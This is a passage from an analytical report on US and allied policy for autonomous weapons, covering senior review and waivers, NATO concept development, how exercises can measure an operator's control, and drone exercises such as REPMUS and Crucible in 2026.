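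Before formal development, the reviewers would have to verify that a commander could confine the drone to a chosen area and time. They would also ask how its design and planned use account for risks to people who are not targets, such as a farmer with a hunting rifle. Surrendering soldiers present a harder problem, because the law forbids attacking them. The developers would need either software that recognises surrender or a convincing reason why the drone would never encounter it. Before fielding, the developers would have to support their answers with realistic tests. If the officials refused approval, the department could not develop or field the drone. If they granted it, the drone could kill people in war without anyone approving the individual attacks. The ICRC wants states to prohibit this kind of weapon outright.

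The developers could avoid the review by removing the autonomous mode and having an operator approve each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a comparable case, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Turning such a drone into an autonomous weapon later would count as a modification and could require senior review. This safeguard works only if the unit or company that changes the software reports the change.

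### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people, including some officials, believe it does. In June 2026 a Defense Department official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive defines weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, exempts some of them from senior review, and sets a procedure for approving others. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and that human judgment does not mean manual control.

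The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is a much weaker condition. The statement could also accurately describe how American forces work today. Either way, the department could start using an autonomous weapon without changing the directive if the weapon was exempt, or if the responsible officials had approved it or waived the review.

### What is known about completed reviews

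No public record shows that any weapon has passed the senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers.

Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. That August, a senior defence expert on autonomy said "We have started that process" and added that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The remark is evidence that the department had begun to apply the new procedure, but it does not show whether any weapon had entered or passed a review. A month later, a spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service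 still reported no public confirmation that the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, part of the annual defence act, requires yearly reports to Congress listing the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved, exempted by waiver, begun to review or refused. The first was due on 31 December 2025. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last.

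These laws make it harder for the department to hide a waiver from Congress, but they do little to inform the public or allies. The reports and notices go to the committees, and the department may put the details in a classified annex. No copy of the first report appears to be public. If the committees have received it, their members may know the answer to a question outsiders have been asking since 2012.

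### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one available to the public. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without publicising it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

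The order itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could support either looser or tighter rules. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires the AI they adopt to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition without anyone approving its shots, though it might not leave the human enough time to correct it.

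Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, questioned the pace. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. The letter, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported, also warned of harm to allied forces and to civilians in host countries. After such an accident, a host government might withdraw access to its bases or airspace. An adversary seeking that outcome could try to provoke such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the United States had fielded too quickly. The warning also matters for multinational exercises, which depend on the same access.

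Other proposals concern the definitions. A Just Security article gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The formation was a "specific target group" when the commander selected it, but the directive does not make clear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they searched the area for its individual tanks. A computer-vision program may be unable to distinguish a tank that left the formation from an identical one that was never in it. The drones would then in effect be searching for a type of tank, which the directive treats as autonomous.

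*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Without this change, if a central program assigns drones to targets and orders them to attack, each drone might look semi-autonomous when examined alone, even though no person chose its target. The proposed definition still covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude a decision-support system that sends every recommendation to an officer for approval, even if the officer is hurried.

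A separate memo from Hegseth aims to speed up the purchase and fielding of weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster purchases of these weapons would not necessarily weaken the senior review, because a supervised system that defends a staffed base against drones is already exempt from it.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

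The Pentagon also began to reorganise the people who would apply the directive while its revision was due. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each armed service will set up its own component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

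The command is not yet a working headquarters. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its first commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operating capability. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new unified combatant command needs Congress's authorisation. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress did not act, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers instead.

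Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would affect how the directive applies to it. The 2023 directive requires the heads of the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to design weapons for human judgment, train the operators and submit weapons for senior review. Combatant commanders must use weapons within their approved limits. A command that both buys autonomous weapons and prepares forces to use them would fit neither role well. The directive would still bind it, as it binds every part of the department, but someone would need to assign it the design, training and review duties.

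The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, has reorganised again. Its *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives one manager authority to develop, buy and field most uncrewed systems. The manager reports to the deputy secretary, who also decides whether to waive the senior review. This may speed up decisions, but it makes the deputy secretary responsible for both delivering weapons and granting exceptions to their review, so Congress has good reason to read the waiver notices closely.

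### Weapons reviews

The senior review is American policy, whereas a treaty requires most countries to review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

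The words "studies" and "develops" mean that the duty begins well before purchase. A state that waited until a weapon was ready for delivery would have little room to change the design. The American directive requires a preliminary review before formal development, a full review before fielding, and a review when the department intends to modify a weapon.

An autonomous weapon is harder to review than a rifle because its lawfulness depends partly on how well its software recognises targets, which can vary with the place and the season. For a rifle, reviewers can examine the ammunition and its effects, and the result will hold for years. Lawyers reviewing the loitering munition that searches for rocket launchers might find it lawful over an uninhabited desert but unlawful over a town where it cannot detect civilians. Their approval would then need to include limits on use, and commanders would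 need to know them. If engineers later retrained the software to recognise lorries, the old test results would no longer support the approval.

A weapons review cannot establish in advance whether each attack will be lawful, so the people who plan and order an attack must still judge that. Article 36 also lets each state choose its review method and does not require publication, so other governments and journalists usually cannot check how thorough a review was.

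### Rules in Britain, Australia and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence set out its rules for dependable AI in Joint Service Publication 936, dated November 2024. The publication's standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. The ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain therefore uses the term control, which the United States avoids, but keeps much of the same flexibility.

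The British and American rules differ in what they cover. The British publication covers AI across the ministry, including software that only advises people. It requires project teams to assess ethical risks and makes named senior officers responsible for applying the rules. The American directive covers weapons, whether or not they use AI. The British rules therefore apply to a targeting program that sends recommendations to a staff officer, but the American directive does not. The directive clearly applies to an autonomous weapon that relies on a simple library of radar signals, but it is less obvious whether rules written for AI do.

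At the UN talks in 2019, Australia described its approach as a "system of control". The system begins with law and policy and continues through design, testing, the weapons review and training. Commanders then set limits for the particular operation, and an evaluation follows the use of force. Like Ekelhof's account of control spread across the targeting cycle, it sets no minimum for the last step. Australia did not join the 42 states that made a joint statement at the UN in September 2025 in favour of meaningful human control, and The Cove calls its position "permissive in form".

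NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the responsibility and accountability principle, people must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and human responsibility must be clear. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles are political commitments by the allies. NATO has no equivalent of the American senior review, and each member decides whether a national weapon complies.

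### China's and Russia's stated positions

China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its papers to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022 described lethal systems that exclude human intervention throughout their operation, that nobody can stop once they have started, and that kill indiscriminately. The papers also mentioned systems that learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all of these features, an off switch would be enough to keep a weapon legal. The trench-searching drone could escape the Chinese ban because its crew could recall it, although the American directive would require senior review.

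Russia has opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient. It accepts in principle that people should control such weapons, but wants each state to choose the form of control. These Chinese and Russian statements are diplomatic positions. They contain no procedure like the flow chart that outsiders could use to check a particular weapon, so outsiders can learn little from them about what either country requires of its own engineers and commanders.

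### Whose rules apply on a shared range

International humanitarian law governs attacks in armed conflict. When soldiers fire at an empty vehicle on a range in peacetime, the immediate constraints are safety law, military orders and national weapons policy. Troops may still practise the wartime rules, and their governments must still review new weapons.

In a multinational exercise, each country's own rules still apply. Suppose the US Army brings a prototype loitering munition to Poland, a British crew operates it, and a Polish radar supplies the targets. The American directive's standards for design and testing apply to the prototype, but the senior review does not, because nobody is fielding it. The British crew remain under British law and their ministry's AI rules. Poland controls the range, the airspace and the radio frequencies, and the 1951 NATO Status of Forces Agreement requires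 the visiting forces to respect Polish law. NATO's principles apply to all three countries as a political commitment.

In practice the strictest country can often set the rules, because each participant can withhold its people, equipment or territory. If British commanders insist that an operator approve every shot, the exercise can proceed on that basis even though the American directive would allow more autonomy. The participants need to agree beforehand on how much autonomy to allow and who may stop a flight. Otherwise a Polish safety officer might order a halt while the British operator waits for an instruction from the American team that built the munition.

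Sharing software is harder to arrange than sharing a range. If the munition were replaced with an American program that combines Polish radar tracks with British drone video and recommends targets to gunners from all three countries, the American directive would not cover the program because it is not a weapon. British rules would cover its use by British staff, and each gunner would follow national orders about when to fire. An error in the Polish data could then lead a British gunner to attack the wrong vehicle on the program's recommendation, even if every participant followed its own rules, and no single authority would be responsible for testing the whole chain.

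## How military concepts are tested and what an exercise can prove

After the participants in an exercise have agreed who may stop a flight, someone must decide what they should learn from it. In NATO, this is largely the job of Allied Command Transformation (ACT), a headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that runs the alliance's concept development and experimentation. ACT's staff handbook (NATO ACT, 2021) uses "concept" to mean a proposed solution to a gap in what forces can do. A concept explains why forces need the solution and suggests who might carry it out, where and how.

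### From a problem to an approved concept

Ideas for concepts come from NATO's defence planning, from commanders' requests and from the lessons of earlier operations. ACT's commander or the Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body, decides whether to start a project. The project team then works through five phases, each ending with a review after which the project can continue, go back for more work, be postponed or be cancelled. The right-hand column of the table applies the phases to a hypothetical concept for defending an air base against ten drones at once.

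| Phase | Main product | What the team can do about human control |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A proposal that states the problem | Make the safety of friendly and civilian aircraft part of the problem |
| Research | Version 0.1, with possible solutions | Set the minimum time an operator needs and decide how to measure it |
| Development | Version 0.5, after limited experiments | Compare designs with the operator in the loop and on the loop |
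| Refinement and validation | Version 0.9, after tests in realistic conditions | Check whether the chosen design meets the requirement |
| Approval | Version 1.0, with a proposal for putting it into practice | Correct the wording or return the concept for more work |

None of the phases has a step devoted to human control, so a team that wants to require it has to add the requirement itself. NATO ACT does, however, suggest that teams look at international law when they begin and ask about legal considerations during research.

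The best place to do so is the problem statement. If it reads "the base's defences fire too slowly", the obvious measure of success is drones destroyed per minute, and a design without an operator will probably score highest. If it reads "stop ten drones without shooting down a friendly aircraft", the team has to find out how well operators can tell drones from friendly aircraft. NATO ACT's *International Concept Development & Experimentation Conference Synopsis* (2023) describes a panel that leaned towards the first kind of measure. The panel held that before leaders delegate some decisions to AI, modelling and wargaming must identify measures of success based on the advantage gained over adversaries. A system could score very well on such a measure even if its operator approved everything.

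Analysts help define specific requirements and measures in the initiation and research phases, which is the time to replace a placeholder such as the "[sufficient time]" in the NATO research group's draft requirements with a number of seconds. During development, the team can still test that number cheaply in a simulator and change the design if operators cannot cope.

After that, the exercise calendar makes late additions difficult. NATO ACT warns that a large exercise can require one to two years' notice. Planners concentrate on the aim of the experiment at an initial planning conference and settle the final design, including the data collection plan, at the main planning conference. Someone who raises human control after the main conference may be able to put an observer in the control room, but will struggle to add false targets or automatic time logs. By the validation phase, engineers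 have usually built the displays. If the team discovers only then that operators have three seconds for each drone, it must either accept this or reopen a design that people have worked on for years. The approving authority can still return the concept for more work, though a late correction is expensive.

NATO ACT stresses that an approved concept is not policy. Member nations are usually responsible for putting it into practice, and may rewrite doctrine, retrain crews or buy equipment to do so. A requirement for human control in version 1.0 therefore applies to a real weapon only if a government copies it into its own specifications. Some concepts are approved without any experiment, because the approving authority can decide that a broad, high-level concept does not need one.

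### The Multinational Capability Development Campaign

Governments also develop concepts together outside NATO's process. The British government's page *Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC)* (2017) describes a US-led programme in which countries share the work of developing concepts and capabilities for coalition operations. In 2013 and 2014, one of its projects examined how autonomous systems could help forces gain access to an area of operations. The project produced a policy document, *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (2014). The participating nations and organisations wrote it as a recommendation, and it does not necessarily represent the official view of any of them.

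The campaign concluded that the level of human control is "an important consideration for the design and operation" of systems with autonomous capability. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020) later quoted this conclusion. It was produced by NATO C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre in Utrecht that studies command and control. The conclusion rightly raises the question of human control at the design stage, but does not specify how much control is enough.

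NATO C2COE added that coalition countries will introduce AI in different ways, and a NATO commander may have to plan with several of these systems at once. It therefore recommended a common standard for describing what the operator does and what the machine does. Without one, two countries could both tell a commander that their drone defences are "supervised" when one has a human in the loop and the other only has a human on the loop.

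The Multinational Capability Development Campaign's December 2024 report, *Multinational Multi-Domain Command and Control Interoperability*, likewise only recommends actions to governments. Recommendations can influence a requirement early, while it is still easy to change, but evidence that operators can meet it has to come from experiments.

### Discovery, hypothesis tests and demonstrations

A discovery experiment looks for problems and possible solutions without trying to prove anything. NATO ACT does this with a table-top game in which teams of six to eight people work through a draft concept in a series of scenarios, typically over three days. Lawyers may attend to advise them. Players working on the air-base concept might find a serious gap in control without flying any drones, for example that nobody had decided who could stop an engagement during a shift handover.

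A hypothesis test compares two conditions to find out whether one thing causes another. For example, a team might predict that operators will reject more false targets if the camera image appears beside the software's recommendation. It would need to test operators with and without the image. Exercises are best suited to another of NATO ACT's categories, the validation experiment, which checks whether the chosen solution does its job for its users in close to operational conditions.

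A demonstration has a more modest purpose. The Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guide for American procurement staff, defines it as an evaluation of whether a prototype can do what its developers built it to do. If an operator approves a shot and the interceptor hits the drone, the demonstration shows that the approval button works, but not what the operator would have done about a light aircraft.

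Organisers have reasons to prefer demonstrations. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Gary Anderson, a retired US Marine colonel, recalls that military staff, civilians and contractors all tried to use Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American experiment, to "validate" their pet projects. The need to train troops during an exercise adds to the pressure. An article from ALSA, an American military centre that publishes tactics for use across the services, contrasts experiments, which should be "safe to fail", with exercises, which "must not fail". A commander who has to prepare a brigade for deployment will not want a prototype to halt the exercise, even if its failure might teach the developers a lot.

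ACT's priorities have moved away from formal validation. Colonel Nicholas Waldron, who headed its experimentation and wargaming branch, told the 2023 conference that the emphasis was now on tests, trials and free play, citing the pace of technological change and the urgency of getting equipment to operators. This is not necessarily bad for research on human control, because free play can reveal mistakes that a script would have prevented. But results are hard to compare when players do something different every time.

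### Four conditions for a valid experiment

Defence scientists from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote the main guide to these problems, the *Guide for Understanding and Implementing Defense Experimentation* (GUIDEx), published in 2006. The Australian Defence Force's *Background for the Basic and Advanced Analytic Wargaming Courses* lists GUIDEx's 14 principles. One is that experiments should meet four conditions of validity. Another is that experiments during collective training need extra care in their design.

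Richard Kass, who helped write GUIDEx, illustrates the conditions in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* with a two-day exercise. A force searches for targets with its old sensors on the first day and new ones on the second, and the experimenters compare the share of targets it finds each day. The same conditions apply to a test of human control, but "the operator kept control" is too vague to test. A testable version for the air base is that it will fire at fewer friendly aircraft if an operator must approve each shot than if the software fires by itself.

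**The capability is usable.** In Kass's example, the new sensors must work and their crews must know how to use them. Kass says the main lesson of most military experiments is that the new equipment was not ready. In a test of human control, the equipment includes the display, the refusal button and the command that aborts an interceptor in flight. A briefing by the US Army Test and Evaluation Command describes the threat to this condition as an asset that "did not work or was not used". If nobody had a reason to abort an interceptor, the exercise provides no evidence about the abort command.

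**A change is detectable.** Too few trials, or too much variation between them, can hide a real effect. If every software recommendation is right, a careful operator and one who approves everything will get the same results, so the trial can't show the operator's effect. The organisers therefore have to mix friendly aircraft and birds with the hostile drones. They also have to keep visibility and workload similar when they compare oversight arrangements.

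**The cause is isolated.** Kass points out that the force might find more targets on the second day because it had practised on the first. An air-base crew could improve in the same way. A clean record could also arise because the software made no mistakes, a range safety officer kept friendly aircraft away, or an engineer from the manufacturer stood behind the operator and pointed at the screen. To separate these causes, experimenters could have half of the crews begin with each arrangement. They could also replay the same recorded tracks to the software alone and count the friendly aircraft it would have attacked.

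For a result to carry over to real operations, ordinary soldiers must use the system under realistic conditions against an opponent who reacts. Bradford and Gellert (2024), who took part in several US Army experiments on future concepts, warn that people can draw exactly the wrong lessons from a badly designed experiment, and they ask for a well-resourced opponent who adapts. At the air base, such an opponent might notice that operators hesitate over light aircraft and send drones along the routes that light aircraft use. Even then, the exercise differs from real operations because the operators know that no one will die if they are wrong.

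According to Kass, no single experiment can fully satisfy all four conditions. Tight control over the trials makes it easier to detect and explain a change, but also makes the trials less like war. Live field experiments are the most realistic, but experimenters seldom repeat them enough to isolate a cause, and new equipment is hardest to operate in the field. An exercise is therefore a good way to find out that operator approval breaks down under real conditions, but it provides only weak evidence that approval prevents errors.

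Kass's remedy is a series of experiments with different strengths. Analysts first run simulations to identify the moments worth watching in an exercise. After the exercise, they adjust the simulation to match what happened and run it again. For human control, the exercise can correct the simulation's assumptions about how long operators take. If the simulation assumed that operators take 12 seconds to judge a track and crews on the range take 25, its predictions for a ten-drone attack are wrong, and analysts can rerun it with the measured time to find out how many drones a crew can handle.

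### What an exercise would have to record

The following table lists measurements that would allow outsiders to judge whether operators at an exercise had control.

| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | When the recommendation appeared, when the operator answered, and the last moment at which a refusal would have worked | An average can hide the attacks in which operators had three seconds |
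| Share of recommendations rejected | Every recommendation and every answer | A low share can mean good software or inattentive operators |
| Errors caught and missed | What each track really was, from a source independent of the system under test | Accurate software gives operators few errors to catch |
| Success in aborting | When the operator gave the order, the state of the radio link, and whether the weapon stopped in time | Success with a clear link does not predict success under jamming |
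| Understanding of the system | The operator's prediction of what the system will do next | Predictions about routine cases are easy |

The share of rejected recommendations is the easiest of these measures to publish and possibly the least informative. Suppose the software recommends firing at 200 tracks, of which 180 are hostile drones and 20 are friendly aircraft. One crew rejects 18 of the friendly aircraft and 2 of the drones. A second crew rejects 2 of the friendly aircraft and 18 of the drones. Both have rejected 10% of the recommendations, but the first crew has prevented 18 wrongful engagements and the second only 2. A crew that rejected one in ten recommendations at random would, on average, get the same results as the second crew.

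Experimenters have to report how many correct recommendations a crew rejects as well as how many errors it catches, because a crew that rejected every recommendation would catch all 20 errors but leave the base undefended.

An operator who always decides within two seconds may be highly skilled or may not be checking at all, and only the record of errors can show which. The time available for a decision matters more than how long the operator takes. If an interceptor takes ten seconds to reach its target and an abort order takes four to take effect, the operator has only six seconds after launch to change their mind.

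These measurements are practical but would take planning. No range officer will send a real light aircraft into a live-fire zone, so the organisers would have to insert simulated tracks into the display or have the system run the whole engagement without firing. They would also need permission from every participating country to publish the results. If the organisers announce only that "a human remained in the loop", they have described the arrangement without reporting any of these measurements.

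### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose a crew completes 300 engagements in an exercise without a wrongful one. The error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not turn up in 300 trials. The result puts an upper limit on the plausible rate, since a higher rate would make such a clean record very unlikely.

Let *p* be the chance of a wrongful engagement in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row will be clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

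(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 1%. A system with a true error rate of 1% would produce such a record about one time in twenty, and a system with a rate of 0.5% would do so more than one time in five. In a war with 2,000 engagements, a rate of 1% would mean about 20 wrongful attacks.

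Thirty trials without a wrongful engagement, which would be a respectable number for a live exercise, rule out only wrongful engagement rates above about 10%. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 such trials. A single wrongful engagement in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures describe the operator and software together. There is much less evidence about the operator alone, because an operator can catch an error only when the software makes one. If the software wrongly recommends an attack in 1% of cases, 300 trials will contain about three such errors. Even if the operator catches all three, their true miss rate could be as high as 63%, by the same 95% standard. If the organisers insert 20 false recommendations and the operator catches every one, that upper limit falls to about 14%. However, operators who see a false target every few minutes will probably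 watch more closely than those who see one a month, so the more precise estimate comes from a less realistic exercise.

### How scripts weaken the result

The calculation assumes independent trials, and scripted exercises usually break this assumption. Crews who run ten scripts 30 times each also complete 300 trials. But if the script entirely determined the outcome, the exercise would have tested only ten situations, and ten clean results rule out only rates above about 26%.

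Most exercises would fall between these extremes. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of runs per script and *r* measures how strongly outcomes from the same script resemble one another. If *r* is 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about 44 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 7%. Analysts cannot estimate *r* from an exercise without errors, because all the outcomes are the same, so they would have to take it from other experiments or guess.

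Operators who run the same script repeatedly may also learn when the friendly aircraft appears. Changing the order or bringing in crews who have never seen the script helps with this, but not with situations that no script includes. Suppose the scripts cover 90% of the situations crews will meet in war, and the other 10% involve unfamiliar jamming or civilian traffic. If crews make wrongful attacks in 20% of those unscripted cases, the overall rate will be at least 2%, twice the 1% upper bound that 300 trials without a wrongful attack seemed to establish.

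Kass recommends testing new equipment in a large exercise using the scenario in which it did best in simulation. Equipment rarely works as well in the field as it did in simulation, and if it fails under favourable conditions it would probably fail elsewhere too. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money on a bad idea, but success in such an exercise is poor evidence of how the equipment would perform in harder conditions. To test human control, the organisers should instead choose the attack in which the software is most likely to be wrong and the operator has the least time to notice.

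## Live exercises with uncrewed and AI-enabled systems

In a mock battle in September 2026, more than 60 uncrewed boats and aircraft attacked a Portuguese frigate off the Tróia peninsula, south of Lisbon. An attack on that scale is a good test of how many targets a crew can judge at once and how often it picks the wrong one, but the organisers did not discuss the outcome at the time. Organisers of large field exercises usually announce how many people, countries and machines took part, and often which systems exchanged data, but they disclose much less about who could approve or stop an attack.

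### REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger

The frigate was taking part in REPMUS (Robotic Experimentation and Prototyping with Maritime Unmanned Systems), which the Portuguese Navy and NATO run every September. The exercise took its present form in 2019, when the navy merged its own experiments with a NATO initiative on uncrewed vessels, according to Seapower's *NATO Uses Unmanned Systems Exercises to Stay Ahead in Capability Development* (2022).

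NATO ACT described the exercise's phases at a conference in 2024, after an edition that brought over 2,000 people from 30 nations to Tróia between 9 and 27 September. Teams first connect their vehicles to the shared networks, then try out solutions to particular operational problems. Finally, naval staffs use the vehicles in mock operations to refine their tactics.

Engineers could test a stop command in the same sequence. They could check that a command from a Portuguese console reaches a British boat, measure how long the boat takes to carry it out, and then see whether a busy crew sends the command in time. The public accounts of REPMUS contain no such results.

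Captain António Mourinha, who ran the Portuguese Navy's experimentation centre, told the conference that command and control was the biggest challenge for autonomous vehicles and that significant legal concerns remained. Before the 2024 exercise, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, led a workshop on the ethics of using such systems in combat, and the European Defence Agency led another on operating them safely among civilian ships.

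In slides on the lessons of the 2024 edition, Captain Nuno Riberio calls the tactical phase "too scripted" and asks whether the event was an experiment or a military exercise. He also recommends a fixed daily window for jamming. This makes sense for safety, because a jammer aimed at one boat may cut the links of several others. But a crew that knows jamming will start at two o'clock can bring its boats close beforehand. The organisers would learn more about lost links if crews knew the window but were not told the exact minute, or were not told whose link would fail.

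REPMUS 24 was also the first edition of the exercise to use a draft NATO standard, STANAG 4817, to control uncrewed vessels, Seapower (2025) reports. The standard lets control software from different countries exchange data and direct the same vehicles. Crews tried running the vehicles from a ship, from shore and from a mixture of the two, according to ESD's *From lab to ship Portuguese Navy charts course towards integrated MUS operations* (2025). This flexibility is useful if a ship loses its antenna, but it creates a new problem for oversight. When control of an armed boat passes from ship to shore, each crew may assume that the other is watching it, so both need to know at every moment which of them can call it back.

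Dynamic Messenger, which NATO's Maritime Command first held in 2022, brings the same kinds of vehicle into the alliance's fleet. That year, REPMUS ran for the first three weeks of September and Dynamic Messenger ran for the last week. Vice Admiral Keith Blount, then head of Maritime Command, said that commanders had to work with equipment many of them had probably never seen. Working with unfamiliar equipment is a realistic test of whether people understand it, provided somebody records what they misunderstood.

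The two exercises ran as a combined event in 2025. It drew around 3,800 people and 260 systems from 22 nations, according to UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine directs forces against NATO warships off Portugal* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *Ukraine's Navy Leads Opposing Force at REPMUS 2025 in Portugal* describes a demonstration in which three uncrewed American boats disrupted a simulated mass attack on critical infrastructure. "Disrupted" could mean blocking the attackers' path, jamming them or pretending to sink them, and an operator's role would differ in each case.

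### The battle around the frigate

REPMUS 2026 ran from 31 August to 25 September. NATO (2026) counted more than 3,700 participants, 300 uncrewed systems, 60 research and development companies and representatives of 36 navies. Executive Digest's *Mais de 300 drones e 1500 participantes* (2026) reported only 1,500 participants as the exercise began. The figures may differ because only one includes ships' crews or visitors.

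The best account of the mock battle is *REPMUS 26* (2026), an article on the defence news site Warsight. The frigate *Bartolomeu Dias* patrolled a zone that NATO had closed to shipping, escorted by up to 30 uncrewed boats and aircraft. The attackers came from a group of Nordic and Baltic participants working with Ukrainians. Their aircraft located the frigate and guided their boats towards it, but did not attack.

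Splitting the work between aircraft and boats could create the gap in the definitions that CSIS wants to close, in which one machine selects the target and others attack it. But in this battle the attackers had one obvious target, identified before they started. The exercise could test whether the machines reached the frigate, but it was a weak test of whether they would have avoided attacking a civilian vessel such as a ferry.

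The defenders had the harder task of telling hostile boats from their own escorts. A boat moving at 35 knots takes a little over four and a half minutes to cover 5 kilometres, so one officer would have time to look carefully at a single boat. If 30 boats approached together and the same officer had to approve every shot, he or she would have about nine seconds for each. Ten officers with separate sectors would have about a minute and a half per boat. Human approval is therefore more practical against boats than against fast aircraft, but only if the ship has enough people. The number of operators and how they divided the work are not public.

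Nine separate control systems directed the vehicles and exchanged data over a mesh network, in which each station can relay messages for the others. Captain Caldeira de Carvalho, who now heads the Portuguese experimentation centre, told journalists that some systems had different tools but that every user saw the same scenario. This shared picture included the positions that civilian ships and aircraft broadcast.

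This should help operators recognise civilians, though small fishing boats often carry no transmitter and a hostile vessel can send a false identity. A shared picture also spreads mistakes, so an officer who checks with a colleague may get the same wrong answer because both rely on the same source. An experiment could easily measure this by planting one false label and counting the crews that correct it.

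Some of the vehicles carried weapons or models of weapons. The Portuguese blog Espada & Escudo's *UFORCE empenhou 11 drones marítimos e 8 drones aéreos em acções multipropósito* (2026) includes a photograph of an attack drone, launched from an uncrewed boat, releasing one of two free-fall munitions. The maker, UFORCE, brought 11 boats and 8 aircraft, which served on both sides of the exercise. The photograph does not show whether the munition was explosive or who ordered its release.

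The larger difficulty is putting the lessons to use. According to Shephard's *Can Portugal solve NATO's uncrewed systems development challenge?*, NATO has spent more than a decade on such experiments but lacks a way to turn them into capability across the alliance. A Danish crew might discover that its stop command arrives too late, but the Spanish navy would benefit only if someone wrote the finding into a shared standard or doctrine.

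### Drone defence from Romania to Latvia

In 2026, NATO experimented with drone defence on land in four events, which it called the Crucible series. Each combined more sensors, weapons and headquarters than the one before.

The first took place in April at Capu Midia, a range on Romania's Black Sea coast. About 500 people and 215 systems formed a single defensive cell in an area 2.5 kilometres across, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Experimentation to Capability* (2026). The equipment included radars, acoustic detectors, jammers and weapons that physically destroy drones. Target drones flew over the sea in swarm-like patterns, and the defenders brought some down. The announcement does not state what share of the drones was stopped or who authorised the shots.

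In June the second event, at Oulu in Finland, linked several cells. Real interference with radio and satellite navigation affected the trials. Captain Joe Pisoni of the US Navy, who directs the series, said in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026) that the team used spoofing and jamming "to our advantage". Real interference is better than a scheduled jamming period because crews cannot plan their day around it. But it is hard to repeat, so engineers comparing two designs under the same interference still need a controlled jammer. The published outcomes cover companies' willingness to connect their products, but not what an interceptor did when its operator lost contact.

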